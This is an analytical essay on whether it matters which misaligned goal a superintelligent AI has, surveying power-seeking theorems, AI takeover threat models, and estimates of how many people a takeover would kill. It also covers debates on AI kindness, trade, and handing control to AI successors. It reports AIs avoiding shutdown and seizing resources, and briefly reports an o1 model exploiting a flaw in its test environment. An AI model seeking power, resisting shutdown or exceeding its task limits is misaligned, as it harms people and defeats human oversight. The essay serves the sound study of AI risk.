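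*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) examines how accurate a goal has to be, measured by how many bits of information a proxy carries about the true reward. Unless the number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable AI that maximises the proxy will cause a catastrophe, and would do better to ignore the proxy. But for any number of bits, there is a proxy that helps a sufficiently limited AI to improve on present conditions. So the same goal could make a weak system useful and a strong one disastrous. Training on a large share of all human writing supplies an enormous number of bits, but they may improve an AI's knowledge of human values without shaping its goals.

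*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a proxy that matches the real goal, except that it also gives a small reward for a means to that goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the goal earns 1,000, but the AI must then wait about a hundred steps before it can try again, so it averages about 10 a step. If the proxy also gives 50 for every step spent at the means, the AI scores higher by staying there forever and never reaching the goal. A miser makes the same mistake when he comes to enjoy having money and so never spends it. The result depends on the AI being able to collect the small reward indefinitely, while the large one is rarely available.

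### How the goods combine

The harm done by neglecting one good depends on how goods combine to make a world valuable. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among four goods. On one view, value is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so each good has diminishing returns, but more of one can make up for a lack of another. On another view, value is the product of the four amounts, so it is zero if any good gets nothing.

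| Units of each good | Sum of square roots | Share of best | Product | Share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 20 | 100% | 390,625 | 100% |
| 30, 30, 30, 10 | 19.6 | 98% | 270,000 | 69% |
| 33, 33, 33, 1 | 18.2 | 91% | 35,937 | 9% |
| 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓, 0 | 17.3 | 87% | 0 | 0% |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The last row shows the paperclip maximiser, which spends all 100 units on something other than the four goods. It scores zero on both views, so anyone who accepts either view would consider its universe worthless.

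How much an AI with a nearly right goal achieves depends on whether the goods can replace each other. If they can, an AI that ignores one of four goods still achieves 87% of the best result, and an AI that cares about only one achieves half. If every good is essential, both AIs achieve nothing. The indifference claim could therefore be true of AIs that maximise paperclips or staples but false of an AI that shares three of four human values.

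Under the product view, it also matters whether an AI lacks a value or holds it too weakly. Suppose an AI maximises a weighted version of the product and gives the fourth good a third of the weight of each of the others. It will choose 30, 30, 30 and 10 and achieve 69% of the best result. Its result falls to 9% only if it gives the fourth good about one thirty-third of the weight. MIRI's aliens with a much lower setting for boredom might resemble either case.

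An AI can care about all the right goods, and weight them almost equally, but still go wrong by misjudging how they combine. Suppose value is the product of the four amounts, but the AI maximises their sum, counting the first good as worth 1% more than the others. It will spend all 100 units on the first good.

The percentages also depend on the scale used to measure value, not only on how outcomes are ranked. Taking the fourth root of the product keeps every division of the resources in the same order, but 33, 33, 33 and 1 then achieves 55% of the best result instead of 9%. Two people could therefore agree completely about which worlds are better and still disagree about whether a nearly right AI destroys most of what matters. Settling that disagreement also requires knowing what risks would be worth taking to get the better world.

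### How much worse than the best is a good future?

Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses gambles to define how much a future is worth. Extinction is worth 0, and the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes, is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two. In the four-goods example, the plain product matches the values of someone who would give up a guaranteed 33, 33, 33 and 1 for a 10% chance of the ideal division and a 90% chance of nothing.

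MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how many of the futures humanity might reach are worth more than 0.5. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happy, free lives, in a world with almost no war, environmental destruction or animal suffering. Most people would probably refuse to trade this for a 60% chance of something even better and a 40% chance of extinction, which implies that they value it at 0.6 or more. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this judgement appealing, but conclude that it is probably wrong.

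They argue that a future could seem wonderful to everyone in it and still have a flaw that destroys most of its value. People might own digital minds and treat them as software. The population might be far too small or far too large. If only conscious experience matters, a society devoted to achievement and friendship might be wasting most of its resources. But if achievement and friendship matter in themselves, a universe of blissful machines might be nearly worthless. A society could get this question wrong without noticing.

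To illustrate this, they model the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected value of the product of *N* factors is 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 for five factors. With five factors, the best one in a thousand futures score about 0.48 or more, while a future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, or 7% of that.

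Much of this depends on the factors being independent. Suppose instead that all five always had the same value, because a society wise enough to get one right would get them all right. The expected product would then be 1/6, about five times as high. Similarly, futures with four good factors and one terrible one will be rare if AI training tends to instil human values together or not at all, but common if each value can fail separately.

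A product of numbers between 0 and 1 also cannot be negative, so in this model nothing is worse than extinction. A universe full of suffering scores 0, the same as an empty one. Allowing negative factors does not fix the model, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a future that was terrible in two respects would count as good. The essay does give negative values to futures worse than extinction elsewhere, when it compares moral theories. But the product model can't support the claim that wrong goals are all equally bad, because it leaves out the outcomes that would most clearly refute that claim.

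The essay also makes a more general argument that does not rely on the product model. The essay calls a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures come close to the best by that view's standards, and "easygoing" if many do. Moral views differ on whether value has an upper limit, what the limit applies to, and how good and bad things offset each other.

| Moral view | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
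| Value has no limit and grows in proportion to resources | Fussy | A future needs almost all reachable resources, put to almost the best use |
| The value of the whole universe has a limit | Fussy | Humanity's contribution is so small that its value is still roughly proportional to resources |
| The difference humanity makes has a low limit, and goods and bads have separate limits | Fussy | A tiny proportion of bad things is enough to spoil the total |
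| The difference humanity makes has a low limit, and goods and bads cancel before it applies | Easygoing | Plenty of good can make up for a good deal of bad |

If value has no limit, an ideal civilisation that settled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because there are about 20 billion reachable galaxies. Even using all of them would not be enough to achieve most of that value, because the best use of a given amount of matter is probably far better than almost any other.

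On a view that sets separate limits on the value of goods and the disvalue of bads, a small amount of suffering can greatly reduce total value. Suppose a happy civilisation around one star gets halfway to the upper limit. If the view treats good and bad symmetrically, a miserable civilisation around one star gets halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars, with misery around just one of them, would then achieve no more than about half of the possible value.

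MacAskill and Moorhouse find the easygoing view implausible. It implies that a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by a larger number of happy galaxies, would be as good as extinction, and that adding one happy star system could make that future near-ideal. They also point out that anyone unsure which moral view is right needs a way to weigh the views against each other, and that the choice of method can change which option ranks highest. The methods they find most plausible give more weight to views without a limit, at least when all the options are better than extinction.

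The choice of view also affects how bad it would be if an AI left humanity one star system and made paperclips everywhere else. If value has no limit, that future is worth almost nothing. If value has a low limit, and one happy star system is enough to get more than halfway to it, the future is worth more than 0.5, because paperclips are neither good nor bad. An AI that spared humanity would then be far better than one that killed everyone. If goods and bads had separate limits, it would also matter greatly whether the AI's projects created even one star's worth of suffering. Anyone who holds either of these views has a strong reason to reject the indifference claim, even though they would consider a universe of paperclips alone worth nothing.

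### What most goals have in common

Other theorems concern what an AI does before it can build anything. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of the instrumental convergence thesis. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. They define the agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. The agent tends to have more power in states from which it can reach more other states.

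Here, "most" reward functions means most of the versions produced by shuffling a given function's rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places to stay, A and B. Being shut down, staying at A and staying at B carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will go wherever the 3 is. Of the six possible orders, two put the 3 on shutdown and four put it in the room, so most versions favour staying on. If the room had a thousand places, shutdown would be best in only one version in 1,001.

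Their theorems extend this reasoning to much more complicated environments. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies immediately is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from optimal agents to many other decision procedures, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

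Turner and colleagues do not prove that AIs would disempower humanity. They conjecture that agents that optimise for the long run would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking has this effect. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so real reward functions are not chosen at random.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random and asks what would follow. The agent in the shutdown example cares only about the state it ends up in, but Gallow thinks a real agent might also care about how it gets there. An AI that loves calculating pi might not want to pause to seize more computers, even if they would let it calculate more digits later.

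If an AI's random desires can cover actions as well as results, it is equally likely to prefer either of two options in a single decision. Gallow still finds three biases when there are more than two options or several decisions in a row. The AI is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose options that lead to further choices. The bias towards keeping its desires is open to dispute, as *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

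None of these biases amounts to a general drive to survive or gather resources. For example, an AI might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. Far more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, because every later choice multiplies the number of plans. An AI with random desires is therefore biased towards roulette, even though it might die. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

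Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if AIs tend to seek power, this would not be enough to predict a catastrophe. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet most would not rob a bank, because they care about other things too. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that AIs would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

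Thorstad also challenges the practice of counting shuffled reward functions. Suppose the engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a vast network of harmless states, each something like counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which gives the engineers a simple way to make an AI harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument that they would avoid shutdown depended on that number.

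These criticisms weaken the prediction less for a superintelligence on the verge of taking over than for AI agents in general. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for most final goals, but shows that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. If one option gives it money and another gives it influence, which gives it more power depends on what it wants to do. This problem shrinks when one option offers near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost anything can satisfy almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Worries about superintelligence concern such agents, though it remains to be shown that an AI would accept the downsides of taking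 that power.

Even if the theorems applied fully to such an AI, they would concern only the means that different goals share. Shuffling the rewards treats all states alike, so for every reward function that ranks a universe of paperclips highest, there is another that ranks a universe of flourishing people highest. Both give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

A defender of the indifference claim could add that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, so almost all shuffled reward functions must favour a worthless one. But this argument treats all possible goals as equally likely, as the argument about shutdown does.

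## Arguments about whether people alive today would be spared

Two AIs could do almost the same things with distant galaxies, even if one killed everyone on Earth and the other left humanity a single star system. Researchers have argued for years, mostly in blog posts and comments, about whether an AI's goal would make this difference.

### If the AI does not care either way

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them whatever its goal. Living things contain energy, which an AI could use to think faster or launch its probes sooner, and so reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. People often reply that the Sun and the asteroids offer far more, but the AI could use those too, and it gains from harvesting life on Earth as long as it gets out more energy than it puts in. If it surrounds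 the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth freezes and people die even if the AI never harvests them.

Soares's other reason is that people who had just built one superintelligence could build a rival with a different goal. He thinks it would be easier for the first superintelligence to kill them than to monitor them closely enough to stop them, since they would be trying to evade the monitoring.

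He also does not expect trade to protect anyone. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and most of the remaining horses are kept because people like them. An AI that could rearrange a person's atoms into a more useful worker would gain by doing so. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) makes a similar point about comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The principle assumes that both countries continue to exist, and it does not imply that humans would produce more with their sunlight than an AI could.

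One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that this leaves out the drawbacks of violence. People would resist, other AIs might stop trusting an AI that had killed its makers, and the atoms in a human body are easy to find elsewhere. The drawbacks of killing people might be small, but the benefit might be smaller still. This objection is stronger if the AI needs to trade with rivals, and so has a reputation to protect, than if it already controls everything.

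This part of the dispute does not depend on what the AI is trying to make. Making either paperclips or staples takes matter and energy, and a second superintelligence would threaten either project. If the AI is completely indifferent to people, the indifference claim looks sound even for those now alive. Soares says explicitly that the post assumes complete indifference and does not argue for it.

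### Goals that a little would satisfy

An AI that wanted very little might have no use for the Sun. Bostrom meant his example of an AI that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips to counter this hope. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where the target is one million, he adds that the AI can never be certain it has finished, because it might have hallucinated the paperclips or falsely remember making them. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, calls the result "infrastructure profusion", in which the AI turns most resources into infrastructure at humans' expense.

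The argument depends heavily on the AI having only one goal. Suppose further checking could reduce the chance of a miscount by at most one in a trillion. The AI will stop checking if it has another goal that the checking would ruin and gives that goal more than a trillionth of the weight. A deadline would also help. An AI that wants to have made a million paperclips by midnight has nothing left to do after midnight, whether or not it succeeded. "As soon as possible" is a riskier instruction because the AI could spend the rest of time checking that it had succeeded.

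Yudkowsky gives several reasons not to expect such modest AIs. If a company built one that went off to live in the woods with a solar panel, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. Training on difficult problems also rewards persistence. When OpenAI tested its o1 model on a computer security challenge in 2024, the software it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the software itself and made it print the secret file. An AI content with "good enough" results might also build a tireless servant that never settles for them, because that would be a good enough way to get things done. Finally, if training leaves an AI with a hundred different goals, a single goal that more energy would always further is enough to make enclosing the Sun worthwhile.

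The o1 example doesn't fully support Yudkowsky's argument, because it shows a system working hard to finish a task, not a system whose task never ends. Stockfish, the chess program he also cites, fights for every pawn, but only until the game ends. The point about a hundred goals is stronger, but it could also support the opposite conclusion. If one unlimited goal is enough to make an AI enclose the Sun, one goal that favours leaving people alone might be enough to make it leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

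### What it would cost to leave people alone

The gap would be tiny. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius *r* at a distance *R*, and sunlight spreads out over a sphere of that radius. The Earth's share of the light is

π*r*² / 4π*R*² = (*r* / 2*R*)².

With *r* at 6,400 km and *R* at 150 million km, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares it with asking Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77, a request Arnault would refuse.

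Commenters pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. But Yudkowsky argues that Arnault spends money on what he cares about, and that being rich does not make him care about any particular stranger's request. If he gave $77 to one random thing after another, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them. This is an argument against the view that the size of the solar system is enough to keep people safe, but not against the view that the AI might care slightly about them. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did want to keep people alive could do it in a much smaller solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs 800 gigawatts, about a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

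Another commenter doubted that humans would have any special claim. A very advanced AI might have a long line of predecessors, each wanting a planet, and might think them more deserving than humans. Someone replied that humans differ from a random good cause because they already exist, so the AI has to do something about the people in its way, while it can ignore most of the things it might create.

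An AI that spared humanity would probably lose more from delay than from leaving Earth its sunlight. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that an AI expanding its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate well before it enclosed the Sun. In a comment on Soares's post, he guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI by about a month. Some galaxies would move out of reach in that time, but he estimates that killing everyone would gain the AI, in total, only a billionth to a trillionth of its eventual resources. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the same thread, calculates that the AI could also guard against a rival superintelligence by assigning several superintelligent guards to every human, which would take few resources compared with feeding the humans.

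Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, gives similar figures. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and moving people into shelters while industry destroyed the surface would take even less. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, might take a trillionth.

Christiano concludes that the AI's need for resources hardly matters, because even a tiny preference for or against humans would outweigh it. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on wildlife, the fair treatment of fictional characters and gods they don't believe in. If he is right, Soares's argument applies only to an AI whose concern for people is almost exactly zero.

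### A billionth of everything is still a lot

An agent can care slightly about something and still be unwilling to spend even a small share of its resources on it. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. That person would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

A billionth of the 20 billion or so reachable galaxies is 20 galaxies, each with billions of stars. Let *v*(*G*) be the value that an AI places on having *G* galaxies, and let *c* be the extra value it places on people surviving. It will leave them alive if

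*c* > *v*(*G*) − *v*(*G* − 20).

How large *c* has to be depends on how quickly additional resources lose value to the AI. The table gives the required *c* for three hypothetical AIs, each with all 20 billion galaxies.

| How the AI values galaxies | How much it must value people's survival |
|---|---|
| Each galaxy counts as much as the last | More than 20 galaxies |
| Each doubling of its total counts as much as the last | More than about 1.4 billionths of one doubling |
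| One galaxy takes it halfway to complete satisfaction | More than about one part in 20 quintillion of complete satisfaction |

The first AI could prefer a world with people in it and still kill them, because it valued the galaxies more. The third would save them even if its preference for doing so were very weak. It would still take over every galaxy it could reach unless it preferred to do something else, so its easily satisfied goal would help people on Earth but do little for the rest of the universe.

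Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming diminishing returns. He meant a kind of concern that does not compete with other uses of matter in this way. He argued that most people, including fairly committed utilitarians, would not exterminate an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. They object to the killing itself, rather than seeing it as an inefficient use of a planet. He accepted that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour people just because they were using some of the matter first, but he did not think it obvious that advanced AIs will be like this. His critics replied that an AI without such attachments would be more capable, and that setting aside a fixed share for small causes is a human quirk.

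Whether an AI would spare people also depends on how patient it is. If it discounts the future at 1% a year, a month's delay reduces the value of everything it hopes to gain by about 0.08%, which is more than 800,000 times as much as a billionth of that value. A concern for humans just strong enough to make a patient AI spare everyone would then be far too weak. But Greenblatt notes that impatience also makes a takeover less likely. Seizing power and colonising space take time, so an impatient AI has less to gain from them and more reason to accept a deal with humans now. A short-sighted goal might therefore lower the risk of a takeover but make it deadlier if it happened.

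### Kindness and pseudokindness

In a separate exchange, Christiano and Soares debated whether AIs would be even slightly kind. Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring about what weaker beings want because those beings exist. He thinks humans devote well over a millionth of their resources to this. Since humans are the only highly intelligent species we know of, he found it strange to be 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness. He also argued that minds with many jumbled preferences have many chances to include a kind one, and that developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well.

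Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. For example, early humans had to trade favours, lived among allies, and understood others by imagining themselves in the same position. AI systems have a different history, so he expects almost none of them to be kind. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. He argued that kindness might well be a fluke if it had depended on one peculiar event, but if ten separate influences each added a little, it would be surprising if other minds had no such influences of their own. This seems a fair reply to Yudkowsky's near-zero probability, but one species is very little evidence, and Christiano's own estimate is only around 50%.

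Others in the discussion thought that Christiano overestimated human kindness. People do spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but they spend much more on eating them, so knowing that humans are slightly kind says little about how a chicken will be treated. Christiano argued against the prediction that an AI would kill people out of indifference. His argument leaves open whether the AI would have stronger preferences that conflicted with human survival.

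Soares preferred the word "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" suggested too much. He granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But there are many wrong ways to satisfy preferences. For example, an AI might grant every wish, so that only the most careful people avoided ruining themselves. It might also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up.

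Soares also denied that humans were kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but he would rather spend it on fish that went on to learn the meaning of friendship. An AI might likewise prefer to do something with people that was only close to what they wanted. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about conservation. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change it too, or might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

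Christiano thought that this made kindness sound harder than it is. When ordinary people try to help someone and find that the person hates the proposed help, they try something else. An AI doesn't need a complete theory of human values to notice that people object to dying. This argument is persuasive for an AI that wants people to get what they want, but less so for one that wants there to be people of a certain kind. During the exchange, Soares shifted a little towards the view that an AI might keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them. He had not tried to quantify his confidence that they would die, and wasn't sure it was above 90%.

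A commenter on Soares's post suggested that AIs might learn respect for boundaries from human culture. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, and it might give them only a small corner of the universe, but it would avoid trampling on beings already there, whether humans or octopuses. It would need to know much less about human values than an AI trying to make people happy, since leaving someone alone does not require deciding what is good for them.

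To protect people, any of these concerns would also have to last. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expects that an AI thinking carefully about its values would drop any special concern for existing beings in favour of better ones that could exist. He thinks he might do the same. Christiano pointed out that this is really a prediction about what people would conclude after long thought, and he doubted it. Competition is another threat, because if many AIs are racing to build successors and seize resources, those that stop to protect people may lose ground to the others.

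### Payment from elsewhere

Even an AI with no kindness might keep people alive if others would give it something in return. It might one day meet aliens who care about humanity and might reward it for sparing people. Another possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, humans who kept control of their own AI in some other part of reality might reward AIs elsewhere that had spared people.

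The argument from trade is speculative, but unlike the argument from kindness, it does not require the AI to care about people. A paperclip maximiser will trade for paperclips, just as a staple maximiser will trade for staples. In the comments on his notes, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 75% that trade would give AIs enough incentive to keep humans alive, provided that the AIs cared about this kind of trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. He estimated a chance of about 35% that AIs would care enough to keep humans alive for their own reasons.

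Critics doubted that an alien buyer would want what people want, since it might be satisfied with stored brain scans, which take few resources to keep and are easy to sell. One commenter on the Redwood Research page gave only a 10–15% chance that an AI would have any reason to keep people alive, mostly because of aliens. Soares considers a sale to aliens plausible, but thinks that people who ask why an AI would kill them usually aren't asking about that.

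### Estimates of how many would die

Greenblatt's notes contain the most detailed estimate. He expects that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. He also counts as death any change made to someone without their informed consent that they would consider as bad as dying. His estimate combines three causes.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
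|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

For the takeover figures, he assumes that industrial expansion does not cause extinction. To estimate the risk from that expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, from kindness or trade. He allows a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing against other AIs, or never gets round to such a minor task. That leaves about a 70% chance that people survive. He raises it to 75% because some AIs might care much more, and others might not want to expand quickly.

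As the table shows, slight kindness could prevent deaths that are a by-product of industry, because avoiding them would take so few resources, but it would do much less for people whose deaths would help the AI to win. A system only a little more capable than humanity might release a virus because people could defeat it if they fought back. Christiano likewise thinks that conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for people to die, since a few days' delay would hardly matter to AIs as a group but could make one of them lose a war. Greenblatt answered that human coups often kill surprisingly few people. Commenters objected that the leaders of a coup usually need a population to govern, and an AI would not.

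In 2023 Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and he later lowered it to 20%. After the discussion of his 2025 notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill over half of humanity to perhaps 35%. Christiano's 50% is the chance that a takeover kills billions, so it isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 50%, which is the average share of people killed.

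One respondent to Greenblatt argues that the average is misleading because intermediate death tolls are unlikely. People facing extermination would fight, and then either stop the AI early or lose the means to prevent it from killing everyone. The respondent compares this to plane accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He or she gives a 29% chance of extinction or something close to it, an 8% chance that an AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If a takeover happens only in the first two cases, it would kill about 89% of people on average.

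People also disagree about whether the answer matters. Greenblatt doubts that lowering the estimate of expected deaths from 90% to 25% should change what most people do about AI, because losing control of the future would be terrible in either case. Shulman thinks that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies. If so, telling them that death is nearly certain when it is not would mislead them about what they care about most. Soares cares mainly about the galaxies, and suspects that other people would too if they thought about it.

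### Which differences between goals matter

For people now alive, it makes no difference whether an AI wants paperclips or staples. Nor does it help if the goal is more complicated, or more interesting to a philosopher. An AI that wanted to prove theorems for ever would need the Sun as much as one that made paperclips. (Whether its theorems would be worth anything is another matter.)

Two paperclip maximisers could be identical except that one refuses to kill anyone already alive. Their futures would differ by perhaps one part in a billion across the reachable universe, but the one that refuses would leave eight billion people alive and the other would leave none. The refusal would have to be firm enough to hold during a hard-fought takeover, since an AI with a mild preference might spare people only after it had won. It would also have to protect people as they are, rather than some improved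 version the AI would prefer.

A limit on how many resources the AI wants could have a similar effect, but it is less dependable. An AI that wants few resources can still kill people who might switch it off, or build a successor with no such limit. If several AIs share power, what happens to the Earth may depend on the one that wants the most resources. Greenblatt expects that if even some of them wanted rapid industrial growth, it would go ahead unless the others agreed to stop it or fought them.

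The claim that it doesn't matter which wrong goal a superintelligence pursues is therefore weakest when applied to the survival of people alive today, which is where most people have the most at stake. For them, the claim holds only if almost all the goals an AI might have include no effective concern for them. Nobody in this dispute has shown that, and estimates of the probability of such concern range from near zero to more than 50%. Survival also wouldn't guarantee a good outcome, because an AI could keep people alive in conditions worse than death.

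## Moral arguments about whether an AI's own projects could have worth

Whatever happens to the people on Earth, an AI that takes over will do something with the billions of galaxies it can reach. If it fills them with paperclips and nobody is there to enjoy the result, few people would see any value in it. But the factories that make the paperclips might need minds to run them, and those minds might enjoy their work. Or the AI might have goals that look strange to humans but that humans would admire if they understood them better. How good such futures would be is a moral question as well as a question about what AIs will do.

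### Deserving concern and choosing well

Much of the debate starts from a 2018 essay by Christiano, which distinguishes two properties an AI might have. An AI is a moral patient if it matters for its own sake how others treat it, for example because it can suffer. It has good preferences if the future it would choose to create is a good one. An AI could have either property without the other. It might be wrong to torment a conscious paperclip maximiser, but that is no reason to let it fill the galaxies with paperclips. An unconscious machine could have good preferences if its goal was to fill the galaxies with happy people.

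Christiano thinks that an AI's preferences matter much more for the long-run future than whether it is a moral patient. He worries that compassionate people who argue that AIs deserve good treatment will unwittingly imply that humans should welcome whatever AIs choose to do. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that the dangers of misaligned AI and of mistreating AI interact, and that avoiding both will be extremely hard if people create AIs that merit moral consideration. For example, retraining an AI that behaves suspiciously might make people safer, but it might also wrong the AI.

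Many people feel that humanity should be happy for its AI descendants, as parents are for their children. They agree that a paperclip maximiser would be a terrible successor, but doubt that a real AI would want anything so dull. Christiano replies that it would be just as accurate to compare AIs with corporations, which people also create. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe and pursue some AI counterpart of profit. This might be valuable in itself, but that is far from obvious. Christiano does not think either comparison is accurate, and the comparison with corporations is useful mainly for tempering the optimism that the comparison with children encourages.

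Appearances could also mislead people, because developers may soon be able to make AIs that are very good at attracting sympathy. Christiano imagines an AI with PepsiCo's goals that seems more human than humans do, so that anyone who objects to its plans looks like a moral monster. He also recognises the opposite risk, since people have often been terrible to creatures that deserved better. He thinks people should study what the AIs they build are really like, and treat those AIs compassionately while the answer is uncertain.

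### Good successors

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and the future with an aligned AI is worth *A*, the gamble is worth

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × *A* = 0.9*A*.

Judged by results alone, a good successor therefore has to achieve more than 90% of the value humans would achieve with an aligned AI. If humans would achieve 0.4 on a scale where 1 is the best feasible future, the AI has to achieve more than 0.36. An AI that would achieve 0.2 would not count as a good successor by this standard, though its future would be vastly better than a universe of paperclips.

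One reader pointed out that human extinction might be worth more than 0, because aliens with valuable lives might settle the galaxies instead. In that case, an AI that reached those galaxies first and filled them with something worthless would be much worse than a nuclear war that wiped out only humanity.

Christiano argues from the golden rule that at least some misaligned AIs would pass his test. He wants to help people in extreme poverty and animals in factory farms, who can offer him little in return, largely because he would want their help if their positions were reversed. He would likewise be uncomfortable if the people of Earth exploited the people of Alpha Centauri. If aligning AI proves difficult, humanity's relationship with a misaligned AI may be similar, since humans have all the power at first simply because they arrived first. If they use it to insist on an AI that shares their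 goals, they may run a serious risk of extinction or end up with an AI that nobody would be happy with. A good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand over control to an alien mind instead.

He would find this extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as humanity, because then neither side would have a better claim. He admits that real AIs almost certainly differ from evolved civilisations in ways that make the comparison confusing. The argument also depends on the AI wanting something worth having. A person who imagines being a paperclip maximiser will want paperclips, but the golden rule alone does not establish that anyone should provide a universe of them.

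His other argument uses a way of building AI that he considers completely impractical:

1. Simulate an Earth-like world, restarting if necessary, until evolution produces intelligent beings with a civilisation.
2. Stop shortly before that civilisation becomes as mature as humanity is now.
3. Show its members the real world and give them control of it.

These beings would run on computers, so they would think quickly and have less to fear from ecological disaster. Christiano expects they would also find it easier to align any AI they built, since it would not think much faster than they did.

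If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own home but gain a new one through another civilisation's simulation. Christiano thinks everyone would be better off with this exchange than with a 10% risk of extinction. However, a selfish civilisation could cheat by keeping its own planet and also accepting someone else's. To prevent this, he proposes testing each simulated civilisation and handing over control only if its members would do the same for others. If one in ten passed, the search would take about ten times as much computing.

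The simulators also can't be sure they aren't in a simulation themselves, with someone else testing their generosity. If they are, they get out by being generous. So even someone who considers only the effects their own choice will cause has a selfish reason to take part, provided the testers can tell real generosity from pretence.

Commenters also pointed out that a civilisation has to be generous specifically to those who choose carefully, since one that would hand control to anybody is no better than a random choice. Each civilisation must therefore predict the choices of others, who are making similar predictions. A computer of limited size cannot fully simulate all these predictions, so the simulators would have to extrapolate from what they knew about alien societies. One commenter thought that this might be about as hard as aligning an AI.

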